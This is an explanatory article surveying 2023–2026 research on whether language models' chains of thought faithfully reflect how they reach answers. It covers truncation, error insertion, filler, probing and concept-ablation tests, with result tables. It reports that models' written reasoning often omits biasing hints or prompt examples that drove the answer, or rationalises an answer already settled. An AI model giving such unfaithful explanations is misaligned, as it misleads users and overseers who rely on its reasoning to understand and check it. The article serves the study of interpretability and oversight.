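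Suppose a model answers the question about Lena with this chain of reasoning: "Lena had no umbrella. The downpour soaked her clothes. Wet clothes are cold and unpleasant. So the answer is (a)." *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used four tests that apply to a chain like this.

1. *Cut it short.* The researchers keep only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and ask for an answer each time. If the model already picks (a) after "Lena had no umbrella", it didn't need the rest.
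2. *Insert an error.* Another model rewrites one sentence to make it wrong, for example "The shop awnings kept her clothes dry". The researchers delete everything after that sentence and let the tested model finish the chain and answer.
3. *Paraphrase it.* Another model rewords the chain without seeing the question. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader wouldn't notice.
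4. *Replace it with filler.* The model gets a row of dots instead of the chain. Each extra token gives a model more room to compute, so a chain might help whatever it says. If dots help as much as words do, the content of the chain isn't what matters.

Small choices in these edits can affect the result. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each chain, because the end nearly always states the answer and the model could copy it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), which uses mathematics problems, prompts the paraphrasing model to keep all the information and stop before the final answer. It also requires inserted errors to match the style of the steps before them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "...", because earlier work had found repeated filler less reliable.

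### If 85 of 100 answers survive

Suppose researchers insert an error like the one about the awnings into 100 chains of reasoning that led to right answers, and 85 of the answers stay the same. This would show that the model's answer usually didn't depend on that sentence being true, but it wouldn't show that 85% of the answers came from shortcuts or that the other 15% came from explanatory reasoning.

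Some of the 15 changes could be due to chance, since models often choose their words partly at random. If 5 answers in 100 also change after a harmless paraphrase, the error accounts for only about 10 of the 15. Those 10 show that a false reason can mislead the model, but they don't prove that the true reason produced the original answer.

The 85 unchanged answers could have come about in several ways, and the text that follows the error gives some indication.

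| What the model writes after the error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "But the story mentions no awnings, so her clothes were wet" | It noticed the error and corrected it |
| "Her wet clothes would have been cold" | It carried on as if the error weren't there |
| "Passing cars would have splashed her anyway" | It found another reason for the same answer |
| "The story is about a downpour, so the rain must be the cause" | It matched words |

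An unchanged answer does not show that a model ignored its reasoning if the model corrected the error inserted into it. *RFEval* (2026) therefore counts a response as faithful if it states the correction and unfaithful if it makes the correction silently. It also counts a response as faithful if it follows the error to a wrong answer, because the answer agrees with the stated reasoning.

Redundant routes are harder to detect. A model might reach (a) both through its written chain and directly from the story. If either route alone is enough, blocking the chain won't change the answer, even if the model normally uses both.

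### Results from 2023

The best-known early evidence that chains of thought can misstate a model's reasons came from Turpin and colleagues in 2023. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the prompt contained worked examples that biased the model towards a certain answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the examples.

Later experiments put hints in the prompt. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite a 2025 result in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. A chain that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but it may still have influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes this argument and applies the filler test to chains that had failed the hint test.

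Lanham and colleagues ran their four tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. The sensitivity scores below run from 0 to 1 and are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted an error.

| Task | Sensitivity to cutting | Sensitivity to errors | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
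| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC, easy questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |

The model relied on its chain of thought far more for algebra than for HellaSwag or elementary science. On OpenBookQA, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) also reports that OpenBookQA answers were the least sensitive to cutting the reasoning short, whichever prompting method the model used.

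On HellaSwag, the chain lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, so it must have influenced the model's answers, changing at least 4.7% of them, mostly for the worse.

Filler didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks, and paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals. For this model, the chains seem to have helped because of their content.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a chain of reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. They suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer confidently without the chain. In a follow-up on addition problems of controlled difficulty, models relied less on their chains when the sums were easier.

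### Why easy questions are hard to interpret

Commonsense questions are usually meant to be easy for people, and many are now easy for models too. A strong model could answer Lena's question immediately and then write a sound explanation that it didn't need in order to answer.

In September 2026, Jia and Mu published a larger version of the error test. They began with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted the rest and made the model continue. They classified 21,238 continuations from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as *silent bypass* (the model ignores the error), *self-correction* (it identifies the error and recovers) or *error propagation* (it follows the error to a wrong answer).

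| Questions | Accuracy before the edits | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma followed errors more often on questions that were harder for it. The pattern also appears within MMLU, where every question has the same format. In high-school psychology, Gemma was 93% accurate and followed the error in 7.5% of cases. In college mathematics, it was 36% accurate and followed the error in 52.2% of cases.

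In three BIG-Bench Hard tasks that resemble commonsense questions, the reported rate of error propagation was 33.6% for ambiguous pronouns, 72.3% for judgments about causes and 85.1% for whether a statement about sports is plausible. These figures may be much too high, because the automatic rule that labeled the answers marked some right ones as wrong when they were words or option letters. Two annotators checked 35 BIG-Bench Hard answers that the rule had labeled error propagation, and moved 40% of them to silent bypass. In a random sample, the annotators' rate for BIG-Bench Hard was 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. That is still higher than their 15% for MMLU.

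The division between bypass and self-correction is less certain. Jia and Mu used a language model to label ambiguous cases. When they tried four versions of its instructions on the answers that survived, the share labeled silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. The human annotators agreed with each other on 97.4% of cases, and they labeled many of the supposed corrections as bypass.

Even a clear case of silent bypass doesn't show that the model used a shortcut. A model may infer internally that Lena's clothes are wet and uncomfortable, then accurately write that down. Changing the written sentence wouldn't undo the inference, because the model can repeat it from the story. Jia and Mu accept this point. Their method measures whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation behind it.

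Training also affects how often models follow errors in their reasoning. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning, followed errors in 2.7% of cases, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and no such training, did so in 62.8%. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers had selected longer DeepSeek chains. But if models trained to check their work usually recover from errors, unchanged answers will become more common and will be weaker evidence of whether a model uses its reasoning.

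### Answers settled before the writing starts

A more direct way to check whether a model already has an answer is to look for it in the network before the chain of thought begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Two of their four tasks need everyday knowledge. The model judges whether a social action is acceptable in one, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible in the other.

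Each layer of a network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. At the last token before the chain, Cox and colleagues averaged these numbers over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and again over those it answered "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

They then measured how closely the activity for a new question pointed along *w*. The AUC is the chance that this measure ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

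| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | AUC before the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports plausibility | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On the social questions, the researchers could predict the model's final answer almost perfectly before it wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning didn't improve accuracy. Answers to the logical deduction questions, where the reasoning helped most, were harder to predict.

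An early answer isn't necessarily a shortcut. The direction *w* may represent a judgment such as "unacceptable", which a model could reach by considering who would be hurt or by reacting to a word like "steal". Either process would happen before the chain and give the same AUC.

Next, Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the answer. While the model wrote its response, they added a multiple of *w* to its internal activity *x* at every token:

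$$\tilde{x}=x+\alpha w$$

A positive *α* pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". These pushes often reversed the answer, more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one example, a model correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. After a push towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.

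In that example, the answer may still have depended on the written reasoning, since the push could have produced the false claim, which could then have produced the answer. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which is better evidence that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have influenced that word directly. Because the push was artificial, these results don't show how often answers bypass the reasoning in normal use.

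Replacing the chain with "..." changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, where 52% changed. Reliance on the chain alone can't explain that figure. When the prompt asked for an answer alone, Gemma got 77.8% of the questions right and 22.2% wrong. Even if it had answered all of that 22.2% correctly with a chain, they would make up only a quarter of the 89.0% it got right with one. The dots themselves probably disrupted its answers. The test included only 50 answers, so the 52% is imprecise, but chance is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

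### When a changed answer misleads

Cox and colleagues also replaced the chains with misleading ones. On questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism, every model changed more than half of its answers. A model can therefore follow a misleading chain even when it doesn't need a chain to answer correctly. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored almost the same on these questions without a chain (87.4%) as with one (87.8%).

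The model may sometimes only be copying the last line of its reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested this on 150 commonsense questions about topics such as social situations, time and causes, with short phrases such as "the fire grows" as answers. The table shows how Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion parameters, did when Garcia gave it reasoning chains with different parts altered.

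| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 9% |
| Full chain, ending with the right answer | 82% |
| Chain with an error in the step before the last | 83% |
| Chain without its last step | 32% to 35% |
| Chain with an error in the last step | 29% |
| Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer | 10% |

An error in the supporting reason made no difference, but an error in the line stating the answer was very damaging. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer, the model repeated that answer in 76% of cases, and a version with 7 billion parameters did so in 66%.

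The reasoning helped somewhat, since accuracy rose from 9% without a chain to about a third with a chain missing its last step. But most of the benefit of the full chain came from having the answer spelled out. The 9% score may be low partly because the answers were free text, and a model could have the right idea but phrase it differently.

Corrupting the end of a chain may therefore make the model seem to depend on its reasons when it only depends on a sentence such as "The answer is (b)". Garcia recommends testing the model without a chain, noting where each chain states its answer and corrupting every part in turn. Larger models seem to copy the stated answer less. On matched arithmetic questions, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong final answer in 59% of cases with 7 billion parameters, 6% with 14 billion and 1% with 32 billion. Garcia didn't repeat the commonsense test at the larger sizes.

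### Measuring confidence as well as choices

If a model has redundant routes to an answer, damaging one may lower its confidence without changing its choice. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with a score called NLDD. They start from the margin *m* by which the right answer beats its strongest rival in the model's raw scores, adjusted so that different models are comparable:

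$$\text{NLDD}=100\times\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If an error reduces the margin from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75, although the model still ranks the right answer first. If the error instead raises the margin from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, meaning the model became more confident.

The study, published in February 2026, covers bracket matching, arithmetic and logic puzzles with made-up words, but no commonsense questions. The puzzles have rules such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus", so a model can't answer from knowledge of the world. Three models got at least 99% of the puzzles right, but their average NLDD was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama 3.1 and −52.5 for Gemma 2. Models with almost the same accuracy can evidently differ widely in how their reasoning chains affect them.

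Ye and colleagues deleted every step after the inserted error, so Gemma's negative score mixes the effect of the error with the effect of a shorter chain. They interpret the score as a sign that Gemma's chain is a rationalisation, which is possible, but Gemma may instead have done better because it had less text.

They also report a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, after which further steps contribute little. Their detailed results don't support such a narrow range. On the logic puzzles, the horizon for both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder was step 16 of 16, the last step in the chain. Late steps may often be unnecessary, but the study tested only 100 examples per task and doesn't establish a general cutoff.

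### Checking the steps instead of their effect

Some methods described as tests of faithfulness measure whether the steps of a reasoning chain follow from one another. FACT-E, published in April by Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), is one of the few recent methods with results on CommonsenseQA.

FACT-E splits a chain after one of its steps and has a model write a flawed continuation from that point. The model then compares the flawed version with the original. The researchers do this because models tend to approve of their own reasoning when they see it alone. In a simplified form, the score is

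$$R=F\times C$$

*F* is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the original, and *C* is its confidence that the chain leads to the right answer. If the model prefers the original in six of eight comparisons and its confidence is 0.9, the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

Sun and colleagues generated several reasoning chains for each of 500 CommonsenseQA questions and kept the answer from the highest-scoring chain. The standard version of FACT-E checks every split, while a lightweight version checks a few chosen at random.

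| Model | Ordinary chain of thought | Combining several answers | FACT-E, lightweight | FACT-E, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.8% | 85.0% | 89.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 83.0% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.6% | 71.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% |

FACT-E usually selected better answers than the alternatives in the table, though often by only one or two points. The standard version makes more checks but did worse than the lightweight one on three of the four models, so more thorough checking of the steps didn't reliably help. Some of the gain could come from *C*, a direct check of whether the chain leads to the right answer.

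None of this shows that a chain of reasoning caused the answer. Sun and colleagues judge finished chains, and a model could have chosen its answer first and then written a chain whose steps fit together perfectly. A circular chain might also do well, because restating the answer is a valid step.

### Testing concepts inside the network

To test whether a model used the idea of wet clothes before it started writing, researchers have to change the activity inside the network, because editing the text can't show this. If they could find the activity that represents "wet" in Lena's question, they could suppress it and see whether option (a) becomes less likely. They could also replace it with the activity for "too small". If the model then switched to (c), that the clothes no longer fit, the evidence would be stronger, because general damage to the network would be unlikely to favour that answer.

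Attribution methods estimate how much each word of the input contributed to an answer, but they can't show whether the model used explanatory reasoning or a shortcut. A high score for "downpour" could come from either an inference about wet clothes or a match to the word "rain".

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested internal concepts by suppressing them. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small additional network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers treat each feature as a concept, although its meaning isn't always clear. The test has four steps:

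1. Have the model answer directly, and record which concepts are active at the point where it gives its answer.
2. Have it answer the same question after a chain of thought, and record the active concepts again.
3. Find the concepts that were active both times.
4. Remove those concepts from the direct run and measure how much less likely the answer becomes.

The result is

$$\Delta p=P(\text{answer})-P(\text{answer without the shared concepts})$$

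If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.25, Δ*p* is 0.55.

The experiment covered five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions from OpenBookQA and the easy part of ARC, which are closest to commonsense, and from sets on logic and arithmetic. Removing the shared concepts had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active concepts had almost none. On the logic questions, removing the shared concepts had 96% of the effect of removing every concept active in the direct run for Qwen3 8B, and 90% for Qwen3 1.7B.

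The match between the two sets of concepts was a poor predictor of their effect. An above-average match made an above-average Δ*p* only 8% more likely. The effect also varied between layers, by as much as 0.3 from one layer to the next in Llama 3.1. Some of the concepts that had an effect never appeared in the written chain.

Wang and colleagues treat a high Δ*p* as evidence of a faithful chain. It shows that the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after the chain. But they included only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain, so the test can't show that the model needed its written reasons. It also can't rule out shortcuts. If a model matched "downpour" with "rain" both times, "rain" would be a shared concept, and removing it could make option (a) much less likely. Ruling out shortcuts would require checking whether the important concepts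 supply a reason, such as "wet" or "cold", or only link similar words.

An intermediate idea is easier to look for in two-step factual questions. To name the currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo, a model can go from Tokyo to Japan and from Japan to the yen. It could also skip Japan, because "Tokyo" and "yen" often appear together. A test without this shortcut would use first and last terms that rarely appear together, and confirm that the model knows each fact separately. Researchers could then replace the model's internal activity for "Japan" with its activity for "India". If the model answered "rupee", it must have been using the country to find the currency.

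Success on such a test would be evidence about recalling facts and wouldn't carry over directly to commonsense reasoning. The currency question has one intermediate step that everyone can agree on, but the question about Lena has several possible ones. Her clothes might be wet, cold, heavy or muddy, and any of these would explain why she changed, so failing to find "wet" wouldn't show that the model had skipped the inference.

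### Limits of internal methods in late 2026

Circuit tracing, the most detailed method, follows how a model's internal features influence one another to produce an answer. According to Cox and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Anthropic researchers found a case in which a model took its answer directly from the prompt instead of from its written reasoning. Jia and Mu note that tracing can distinguish real use of the reasoning from rationalisation, but that it takes a lot of work and covers individual examples. It therefore can't yet provide figures for a whole benchmark, such as the share of correct CommonsenseQA answers that depended on a synonym.

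Methods that run on thousands of examples are harder to interpret. Jia and Mu trained small classifiers to predict from Gemma's internal activity whether it would ignore, correct or follow an inserted error. The classifiers were 99.9% accurate at first, but their accuracy fell to 75.0% once the researchers improved the labels. The original classifiers had largely learned the shortcut of recognising which kind of edit the researchers had made.

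Researchers can sometimes read a behaviour from the network without being able to control it. When Jia and Mu pushed Gemma's activity along a single direction that their classifier had found, the model's behaviour didn't change. Pushing along eight directions at once changed the outcome for 14 of 57 answers that had followed an error.

Jia and Mu, and Wang and colleagues, used models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Cox and colleagues did the same in their main experiments, but also tried their method on one model trained to reason at length. They could still predict some of its answers before the chain of thought began, but had little success changing them.
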